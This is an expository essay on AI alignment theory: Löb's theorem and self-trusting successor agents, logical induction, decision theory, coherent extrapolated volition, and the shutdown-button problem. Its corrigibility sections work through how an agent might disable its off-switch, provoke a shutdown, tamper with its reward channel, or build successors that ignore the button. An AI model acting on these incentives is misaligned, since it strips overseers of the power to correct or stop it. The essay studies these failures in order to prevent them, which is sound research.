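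The drawback is that the level drops with each handover. An agent that starts at level 100 can hand over to one at level 99, which can hand over to one at level 98, and so on. After 100 handovers, the agent is at level 0 and cannot approve another successor this way. Yudkowsky and colleagues had imagined a million code changes in a row.

The designers could start at level one million, since such a theory is not hard to write down, but they would then have to choose, before the first rewrite, how many rewrites there could ever be. Starting at an infinite level does not allow endless rewrites either. An agent at the first infinite level, ω, can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one, say a trillion, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the last. Higher infinite levels also allow only finitely many rewrites, because every descending sequence of levels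 ends.

Each lower level also proves fewer theorems. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris described a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, which grows more heads after almost every cut. The player always wins, however badly they play. If T is Peano arithmetic, level 0 can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights in a single proof. Level 1 can, because its axioms imply that all those separate proofs are correct. So a successor with better hardware than its parent might be unable to prove things that its parent could.

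### Two ways to avoid the descent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which an endless line of agents approve each other and no agent's theory falls below a fixed strength. Both start from an idea that doesn't work, an endless sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, all containing T, each with axioms stating that whatever the next one proves is true. These theories are inconsistent, even though none has an axiom asserting its own soundness. They are identical apart from the numbering, so raising every index by one turns a proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, and U₀ can prove that this always works. U₀ therefore proves that whatever U₀ proves is provable in U₁ and hence true. By Löb's theorem, U₀ then proves everything.

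The first construction adds a condition to the axioms. Uₙ now includes the axiom that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. To apply the axiom, an agent checks only *n*. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the check always succeeds, and each agent can trust the next. The index-raising trick would require proving the condition for all numbers, which amounts to proving that ZF is consistent, and T is too weak to do that.

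The drawback is that U₀, though consistent, proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which is almost certainly false. U₀ proves that if the guard held for every number, the trick would succeed and U₀ would be inconsistent. From this it derives that the guard fails for some number, which means that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that used U₀ would confidently bet that set theory is inconsistent.

In the second construction, parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Under its extra axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. An agent can therefore trust a successor's proof, but only with κ lowered by one.

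Induction on κ shows that the axioms are consistent. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, because they apply only when κ is greater than 0. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number *n*, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is *n*, which is what the new axioms assert when κ is *n* + 1. The axioms therefore hold for every natural number κ. People outside the system can take κ to be as large as they like, and conclude that a line of a million handovers is safe.

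The agents themselves cannot do this, because their theory never proves that κ is greater than 0. Each agent knows only that its successor is safe if κ has not reached 0. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that believed the theory, since nothing in the world corresponds to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the descent can be avoided in principle, but they did not offer either construction as a realistic way for an AI to reason.

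### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Yudkowsky described an example in a 2013 note, *The Procrastination Paradox*. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a certain button, with no deadline. Each day the agent can press the button or leave it to a successor built in the same way. It presses the button only if it cannot prove that leaving the button alone will also achieve the goal.

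On the first day, the agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will do only what it has proved will lead to someone pressing the button, and that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true. The first agent has therefore proved that someone will press the button even if it waits, so it waits. The next day's agent finds the same proof and waits too, as does every agent after it. Nobody ever presses the button, so every one of these proofs has a false conclusion.

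With a deadline, the button gets pressed because the agent on the last day cannot leave it to a successor. It also gets pressed when each agent uses a weaker theory than the one before, because the agent at level 0 has no successor it can trust. In the first of the two constructions, trust never runs out, so every agent can leave the button to the next. Mathematicians working on tiling therefore needed a form of trust strong enough to overcome the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem but weak enough that some agent would press the button.

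### Trust by degrees

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried probabilities in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to a statement φ. The agent can also consider statements about P itself. The authors asked for the following reflection principle, for any statement φ and any fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

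If the agent's probability for a statement lies strictly between two bounds, the agent is certain that it lies between them. A coherent assignment of probabilities with this property provably exists.

A version of the liar paradox shows how such an agent avoids contradiction. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below one half". If P(G) were 0.3, the principle would make the agent certain that P(G) is below one half. This is equivalent to being certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the agent would be certain that P(G) is above one half and therefore that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every other value except exactly one half. The agent then knows that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or any closer bounds around one half, but it avoids the contradiction because it is never certain which side of one half P(G) is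 on.

The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the principle in their paper, nobody had yet built an agent design on it. The procrastination problem also came back for agents that use this principle, in a version Fallenstein described in a 2014 working paper.

After attending an institute workshop in December 2013, Weaver used *assertibility* instead of truth or provability. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Anyone who has established A may conclude that A is assertible, but the axioms omit the reverse step from "A is assertible" to A. They also omit the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. These two omissions keep self-referential sentences from causing a contradiction.

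A theory with these axioms can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rule of inference leads from assertible statements to assertible ones. Weaver also proved that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or proves that such a statement is assertible. He then gave machines a new rule that if A is good enough grounds for an action, so is "A is assertible". This lets a machine that learns its assistant has proved A act without reading the proof.

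The rule also covers cases missed by a simpler rule that accepts "provable" in place of "true" for single statements. A theory S can prove that, for every number *n*, S proves that *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Either *n* encodes no such proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S cannot prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, since that would prove its own consistency. A machine using the simpler rule therefore could not conclude that its theory is consistent, while Weaver's machine can conclude that the consistency of its theory is assertible, and act on it.

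The trust in this system comes partly from the designers, who install the new rule because they believe the underlying theory is sound. Weaver was clear that the system does not solve Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's main problem, which is that a parent that lets its successor *act* must approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. To get that approval, Weaver needed an endless sequence of unspecified numbers, each greater than the next, which serve much the same purpose as κ. He thought it unlikely that the problem "as it is currently posed" has any standard solution.

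### What the 2013 paper left open

A real successor will also have sensors, so it will learn things its parent never knew. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had to use set theory to let a parent trust conclusions drawn from sensor data without listing every possible reading. This brought back the descent, in which each parent needs a stronger theory than its successor. They expected the κ method to handle this too, but did not write out a proof.

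Probability raised a deeper problem. In logic, new information never invalidates an old proof, so a program that suggests proofs to a trusted checker can do little harm. At worst, it withholds a good proof and nothing happens. But new information can change an expected value. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and is offered a coin toss that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The average is $30, so the agent accepts. If it learns that the coin has landed tails, the bet is worth $10 and it should refuse. A suggesting program that hides the result can lead the agent into a bad decision. The paper's remedy, which it presents as crude, is to make the agent observe every uncertain quantity before it acts.

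Limited computing power was the other open case. An agent that cannot examine every option cannot reliably pick the best one, and the obvious substitutes can fail badly. One is to accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If the target is 2 × 10¹⁵ and the agent finds an action worth 10¹⁶, it might take that action with probability 30%, do nothing with probability 60%, and destroy 10¹⁶ units of value with probability 10%. This plan is acceptable because its expected utility is 2 × 10¹⁵. Another substitute is to replace the current plan with any better one the agent finds, as the Gödel machine does. An agent meant to save humanity from an asteroid might start with a plan to do nothing, then find the plan "save a thousand people, then shut down for good". It would carry out this better plan and never find the one that would have saved everyone.

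Yudkowsky conceded in the announcement that the paper's content was "very far off" from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it by analogy, arguing that knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but that someone who could not describe even the unlimited player would be confused about chess itself. One commenter was not persuaded that this was the right idealisation. The commenter argued that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions, and that if there were ten billion equally plausible models, work on one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do.

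The paper turned a vague worry about goal stability into questions whose answers can be checked, and the list of its failures is informative. But the chess comparison assumes that realistic self-improving AIs will be limited versions of the idealised agent, as Deep Blue is a limited version of the perfect player. The theorems cannot establish that assumption. By 2015 MIRI itself considered it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, though it defended proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors.

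### When agents keep their goals

Later theorists often dropped proofs and asked when an agent that maximises expected utility would choose to keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues tested the Gandhi argument this way, using a model in which an agent can replace its utility function or its way of choosing actions at any step. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. They call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A hedonistic agent types the command because its new utility function will give every future the highest score, and they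 prove that making this change is an optimal policy for it.

An agent that judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that modifying itself won't affect its behaviour, is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. The third kind of agent also uses its present utility function, but foresees how each change will affect what it does. It predicts that it would stop trying to win at chess if its utility function gave every outcome the same score, so it doesn't use the command that would make this change. Any modifications this agent does make provably leave it acting optimally by its original goals.

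So the Gandhi argument is correct if Gandhi judges the pill by his present values and knows what it does. But the theorem also assumes that the agent calculates the expected value of every option perfectly. Such an agent has no need to trust a smarter successor, since it can already evaluate everything the successor might do. The theorem therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it reveals little about agents that do need that trust, which was the case the institute cared about most. Everitt and colleagues add that keeping a goal can be a problem, because if the designers got the first utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

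What happens if the agent is slightly imperfect? Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and let the agent choose actions that fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts utility for each step of delay, and let utility per step lie between 0 and 1. The most an agent can then hope for is 1/(1 − γ). After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the value the agent stands to lose from then on can be as large as

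ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 100. The possible loss starts at 0.01, grows to about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500, and reaches the maximum after about 920.

The growth comes from discounting. At γ = 0.99, one unit of utility 500 steps away is worth less than 0.007 today. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 today will therefore tolerate a modification that loses it 1.5 units 500 steps from now, and its modified successors can make further mistakes of the same kind.

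Mistaken knowledge, by contrast, causes losses that do not compound. Tětek and colleagues find that an agent that optimises perfectly but has a utility function that is off by 0.01 can lose about 2 out of 100, and that this loss does not grow because the agent protects its nearly correct goal from further change. An inaccurate picture of the world can cause a large loss from the start. With the same γ, their formula gives a possible loss of more than 99 for an error of 0.01 in the agent's predictions.

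This is the closest result in the theory to the argument that small risks accumulate over many rewrites, though the mechanism differs. These are also worst cases, since the paper assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human can correct it. The paper does not claim that a typical agent would do so badly.

### Newer logics and tiling theorems

Ahrenbach returned to Löb's theorem in 2024 and asked which logics of knowledge and belief are subject to it. The standard ones are, once agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. They combine a principle such as "agents never believe contradictions" with positive introspection, which says that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Positive introspection plays the same role as the claim in the proof of Löb's theorem that if T can prove L, it can prove that it can. Ahrenbach's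 two "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection, so the proof fails in them. The stronger one makes the modest requirement that an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it *knows* the statement.

This may suit human-like reasoners, who are often unsure what they believe, but it is less useful for a machine whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like T. Whenever such a theory proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable, so the machine has positive introspection whether or not its designers want it.

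Work on tiling has continued with agents that use probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose in advance what to do after each possible observation. According to the theorem, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that leaves it unmodified, provided that its probabilities are coherent and it is logically omniscient, meaning it sees every consequence of its beliefs at once. No real agent is logically omniscient, and assuming omniscience removes the gap in ability between parent and successor that made the original problem hard.

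The follow-up replaces the omniscient agent with one that learns. This agent makes errors when it estimates the value of its options and when it works out which option is best. The errors only add up, so if they are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, a self-modifying action can look better than the alternatives by at most 0.035. If the agent learns by logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, it can make the average error shrink towards zero. The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's choices after one observation are statistically independent of its choices after another. Without that assumption, the agent must either settle for a weaker kind of optimality or commit to exploring its options.

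Unlike Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, this requires no false beliefs about set theory and no mysterious κ. But its guarantee is weaker, because an average error that shrinks to zero still allows an occasional large one, and a single bad modification may do lasting harm if the agent cannot undo it.

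## Theorems about belief, choice and goals

The work on trust between agents left open how an agent should handle uncertainty and limited computing power. A theorem that an AI "will always try to be Friendly" would have to cover both and define the goal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) turned these gaps into a research agenda for MIRI. It lists fourteen "technical problems", including the Löbian obstacle, and one "philosophical problem".

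### From one theorem to a list of prerequisites

The agenda starts from three challenges, which are building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it, formally specifying good goals, and ensuring the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early designs will contain mistakes. Eight of the fourteen technical problems concern reliability, because the researchers found the most questions there that they could start on immediately.

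Soares and Fallenstein thought that confidence in an AI required an exact understanding of both the problem it should solve and why the actual system solves it. Explaining why the system works comes close to the old idea of a friendliness proof, and they thought it would have to wait until somebody had a practical design. Their agenda therefore concentrates on stating the problem. It also leaves out program verification, which means proving that code meets its specification. They called verification "absolutely crucial", but many researchers were already working on it, and they wanted neglected problems. In 2014, then, MIRI was trying to work out what a theorem about a particular program should state, not to prove one.

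The model for this was Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, and chess moves do not. Shannon described a procedure that would play perfectly on an unlimited computer. The procedure follows every line of play to its end, marks the final positions as wins, losses or draws, and works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. No real computer can do this for chess. Nearly half a century later, Deep Blue searched some of the possible lines of play and estimated the rest. But Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in such shortcuts without understanding the full procedure.

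In the 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*, Soares used the analogy to choose problems by asking what nobody could solve even if the task were far simpler. For example, programmers with a computer the size of Jupiter still would not know what program to write, even if they only wanted the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. Soares concluded that researchers lacked basic concepts as well as computing power. The method produced far more problems than MIRI's three-person research team could study.

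In the comments, Jacob Cannell objected that modern AI was a field of approximations, like computer graphics, where people test new techniques without proving that they are better. He added that assuming unlimited computing power might even make the right method harder to find. Soares answered with the example of expert systems, programs from the 1970s that relied on large collections of hand-written rules. They had seemed unavoidably messy until Judea Pearl and others developed cleaner methods based on probability theory. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, whereas neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere. Cannell was right about which methods would spread, but the success of neural networks does not refute Soares's main claim that people could not safely rely on very powerful systems they did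 not understand.

### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

Someone may know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know its output, because they haven't had time to work it out. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. No real agent can meet this standard, least of all one trying to predict a successor's program.

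Their solution treats beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has shares worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 30%, anyone may buy or sell its shares at 30 cents. Each day a theorem prover outputs more proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

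A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every possibility that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits it.

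Many sensible properties follow from this condition. Suppose a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and since exactly one is true, the pair is worth $1. A trader who could do this repeatedly would profit without limit, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1. Or suppose that shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 15 cents. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient program can find, about a tenth of these shares pay out, and a trader who sells them gains 5 cents each on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, and it can do so long before anyone calculates the digits.

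Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, limits their budgets and pools them into one trader, with ever smaller stakes for those further down the list. On day *n* the algorithm finds prices at which the pooled trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so neither the pooled trader nor any of its members can exploit the prices.

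Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. This requirement also resolves the liar paradox, here the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying just below 50 cents to selling at 50, no price would balance their orders. With smooth orders, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. This resembles the answer in Christiano and colleagues' 2013 draft, except that a logical inductor can compute its prices.

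For self-modification, the most relevant theorem concerns the reasoner's trust in its own future beliefs. Roughly, for any statement φ and any probability *p*,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". Suppose a logical inductor now thinks φ unlikely. If it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, its probability for φ under that supposition is still at least about 95%. Löb's theorem denies a proof-based agent the corresponding step from "my successor will prove φ" to φ. The exact version of the self-trust theorem leaves room for exceptions such as the sentence about 50 cents, which is false whenever the reasoner comes to believe it strongly.

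A logical inductor can also trust arithmetic without the strange beliefs that one of the 2013 constructions required. On each day *n*, a logical inductor working from Peano arithmetic assigns a probability to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer, where *f* is any computable function, however fast it grows. This probability approaches 1 as *n* increases, but the probability assigned to arithmetic containing no contradiction at all does not approach 0 or 1.

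This trust covers what a later version of the same reasoner will believe, but not what a successor will do, which was the question for the agent at the dam.

The guarantees also hold only in the limit. If someone replaced the prices for the first billion days with nonsense, the sequence would still meet the criterion, because a trader can win only a finite amount in a finite time. Nor can there be a general rule for how long to wait. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every provable statement and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Someone could then find out whether any given statement is provable by running two searches side by side:

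- One search looks for a proof. If the statement is provable, this search succeeds.
- The other looks for a margin and a day past the rule's deadline on which the price is still outside that margin. If the statement is not provable, this search succeeds, because a logical inductor never approaches certainty about a statement that has no proof.

One of the searches would always finish and settle the question. But no program can decide provability in general, so there is no such rule.

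An AI that relied on such a reasoner would need good beliefs before its first rewrite, but the theorem doesn't show when it would have them, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged. They derived twelve of the seventeen properties that they and earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. Their algorithm is far too slow to use and has no way to choose which questions to work on. They wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and the short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the work as a partial solution. Outside MIRI, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) called the model "impressive". Logical induction is the strongest result on the list because it replaced a vague question with an exact criterion and a proof that a computable reasoner can meet it.

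### What would happen if the agent did something else

An agent that maximises expected utility compares what would happen under each of its possible actions. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take exactly one of them in a given situation, so it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others.

Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the difficulty. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In their example, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed, since neither player can influence the other. Defecting then looks better whether the copy cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so both copies defect and get 1. But two copies of one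 program always choose alike, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and cooperating gives the better one.

A good theory should therefore change the copy's choice along with the agent's. Nobody had an exact rule for when to do this. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.

Bárász and colleagues obtained an elegant partial result about programs that read each other's code before playing. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose it meets a copy of itself, and let φ be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so φ is true. The programs' theory can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, which also keeps agents from trusting their successors, the theory then proves φ, so both programs cooperate. No opponent can exploit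 them by defecting.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, taking into account everywhere that procedure runs. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues judged that the theory seemed to avoid all known weaknesses of its main rivals. But it needs an account of what would happen if a program gave a different output from the one it actually gives, which the 2014 agenda had listed as an open problem. Logical induction doesn't provide that account either. Once a logical inductor is nearly certain that it won't take some action, the logical induction criterion guarantees little about its beliefs on what would happen if it did.

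### Finding diamond in a world model

Theories of ideal learning usually place the learner outside the world it studies. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that receives one bit at a time, considers every computable process that could be producing the bits, and gives simpler processes more weight. Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards. But a real machine runs on hardware that is part of the world it has to model. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the learning problem is for such an agent, which worlds it should consider possible, and how to measure its success, but they had no formal answer to any of these questions.

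Soares's diamond example shows that even a perfect predictor may be useless for pursuing a goal. A chemist can easily define diamond as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. But a Solomonoff-style predictor treats each hypothesis about the world as a black box that outputs future observations. Nothing inside the box is labelled "carbon", so the AI cannot count the diamonds in a predicted future.

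Programmers could avoid this by having a box output a score for the AI to maximise. Soares thought that people already knew how to solve such problems with unlimited computing power. But unless the box is indestructible, the AI will probably tamper with it, much as AIXI might tamper with its reward channel. An AI that makes real diamond has to find diamond in its model of the world, and find it again each time the model improves. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem. It resembles the problem of finding the old lady among the particles, except that here the goal is perfectly clear.

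One commenter on Soares's essay thought that the question came from imagining an agent with a single true model of the world. The commenter argued that a machine with limited resources would instead switch between several models, some coarse and some detailed. It would have to link "carbon atom" in the coarse model to the right arrangement in the detailed one, and the commenter expected ordinary AI research to solve this, since no general AI could work without it. That may be right about building capable machines, but a proof would still need an exact statement of what makes such a link correct, and an AI can work well without anyone having written one.

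### Coherent extrapolated volition

Diamond was a stand-in for a much harder goal. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should pursue what people would want under better conditions, instead of a list of values written by its programmers. The idea depends on a difference between what people decide and what they want. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this serves Fred better by giving him box B, which he would have chosen with the same knowledge.

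Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, it would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

Each part of this description needs a definition, and nobody ever gave one. The AI would have to locate a person in its model of the world, which is harder than locating diamond. It would then have to separate the person's wishes from their mistakes, which it could not do from behaviour alone. Someone who picks box A may want what is in it, or may want the diamond and be wrong about where it is. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can learn anything about a person's goals from their actions without some assumption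 about how the person errs. The AI would also need a method of extrapolation, because what people would conclude may depend on what they learn first, and a rule for how much agreement counts as "converge".

The proposal also fits awkwardly with the idea of an invariant. In a June 2004 message, Yudkowsky described the collective volition as the process that would decide about the AI's own code, rather than an external target for a separate AI to hit. He wrote that this process might choose to change itself or to write something other than a Friendly AI. A proof could at most show that the AI follows the process, whatever it decides, and that would require a formal description of the starting point.

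Ten years later, Soares and Fallenstein described such questions as "largely still in the realm of philosophy rather than technical research", though they mentioned Christiano's sketch of one way to extrapolate a person's judgment. Their agenda concentrated on the more modest aim of building an AI that learns values from examples. Such an AI can go wrong in the same way as Yudkowsky's smile-recognising AI. After seeing happy people labelled as good, it might build large numbers of smiling puppets. They hoped for a system that would notice that its examples didn't distinguish people from puppets, and ask for clarification.

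By 2018 researchers elsewhere had exact mathematical models of how a machine can learn goals from people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published one in 2016, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine learns it by watching and interacting with the person. Such models define what it means to learn a goal, under assumptions about how people behave, but they don't define what people would want if they knew more.

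### The shutdown button

If the first specification is likely to be wrong, people must be able to correct it, but the goal stability that the tiling research sought makes this harder. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied this conflict in *Corrigibility*. MIRI was still using the old name when it released the paper in October 2014, crediting three of the authors as the institute's "Friendly AI research team" (*New paper*, 2014).

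The paper reduces correction to a single button. The agent acts, its programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A solution should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. It builds only successors that also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

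Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a one-half chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average. If disabling the button reduces the agent's payoff by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, and therefore disables it. If the designers instead make shutdown worth 30, leaving the button alone is worth 20, but the agent can get 29 by provoking its programmers into pressing it, if this also reduces its payoff by 1. It might do something harmful to frighten them. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) later defended giving an AI the goal of shutting down, partly because an AI that escaped human control would then switch itself off, and argued that the risk of such manipulation is less serious than it looks.

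Utility indifference is designed to reach the point between these two cases. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong introduced it in *Utility indifference* (2010) with the story of a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns on humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the guard, unless it did not care about the explosion. In the button example, adding 8 to the value of shutdown makes the agent indifferent, because both outcomes are then worth 10. Disabling the button or provoking a press would lower that value by 1, to 9.

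The agent's prospects change over time, so the designers cannot fix the 8 in advance. Soares and colleagues recalculate it for each action *a*:

compensation(*a*) = (expected normal value if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown value if somebody does).

In this example, the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8. They proved that with this compensation the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any utility, however little, just to change the chance of a press.

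The same theorem shows why the agent won't keep the button in its successors. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button lowers its utility by 0.1.

| | Normal value | Shutdown value | Compensation | Total if somebody presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −50 | 60 | 10 |

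The shutdown value falls to −50 because machines that keep running after a shutdown could be disastrous. But the compensation rises to cover the loss, so the agent prefers to save the 0.1. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, also requires a solution to make the AI want to keep the switch working, even when it can rewrite itself.

Soares and colleagues found a second flaw. Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts as if nobody ever will. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Since the agent assumes the button will stay unpressed, it calculates that the coin must land heads and that building the arm is worth 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't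 make heads more likely.

The paper suggests that a better theory of "what would happen if" might fix this flaw, which makes one unsolved problem on the agenda depend on another. It offers less hope for the problem of successors, because an agent cannot put effort into preserving the button and still pursue its normal goal exactly as before. Telling the agent to preserve the button at any cost would not help, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. "Shut down" is also hard to define for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building.

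An alternative is to make the agent unsure of its goal, so that it treats a press of the shutdown button as evidence that shutting down is better. Everitt and colleagues report that this works under some assumptions about the person's rationality and the agent's uncertainty, but that the agent may ignore the button if it expects the person to make mistakes. Soares and colleagues also objected that an agent can be uncertain about the facts without being uncertain about the rule that its programmers got wrong. For example, an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and left to learn what satisfies them, may study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

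In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong used indifference in a less ambitious setting, to design versions of common learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions. The 2015 paper had described the problem as "wide-open" for a self-modifying AI.

### What had a formal definition by 2018

In May 2018 Everitt and colleagues considered it an open question whether any of the work they had surveyed would lead to mathematical guarantees stronger than the trust people might place in an emulated human brain. The table shows which parts of "try to be Friendly" had exact definitions by then and which did not.

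| Part of "try to be Friendly" | Formally defined by 2018 | Not yet defined |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the world | Ideal prediction by a learner outside the world | The same for a learner that is part of the world |
| Judging unproved mathematics | The logical induction criterion | Good judgment within a known time |
| Recognising what the goal refers to | Rewards that arrive through a fixed channel | Diamond, or a person, in a model that changes |
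| Choosing an action | Maximising expected utility when the result of each action is known | What would happen if a fixed program acted differently |
| Trusting a successor | Approval by idealised agents that rely on proofs | Approval by agents with limited computing power and uncertain beliefs |
| Accepting correction | A simple model of a shutdown button, with no solution that meets all five conditions | Willingness to accept correction in general |
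| Having a good goal | Learning a goal from behaviour, given assumptions about human error | What people would want if they knew more |

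## Outside reviews of the programme, 2003 to 2017

Outsiders had pointed to several of these gaps years before 2018. Some doubted that anyone could specify the goal, and some thought that a team that insisted on proof would lose the race to build advanced AI. Others thought the mathematics fitted only one imagined kind of AI, or was not very good. These objections are largely separate, since a theorem could be correct but apply to the wrong kind of AI, or be relevant but come too late.

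### Hibbard on goals and proof

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was an early critic who examined the institute's documents in detail. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without any rigorous standard for them. He expected the organisations that owned the largest computers to define such words to suit themselves. Unless a public movement forced them to do otherwise, he expected companies to build AIs that sought profit and governments to build AIs that sought power. He also pointed out that no rigorous standard would govern an AI's goals until it became superintelligent, because applying the institute's definition of friendliness required an in-depth understanding of most people's minds that only a superintelligence could have.

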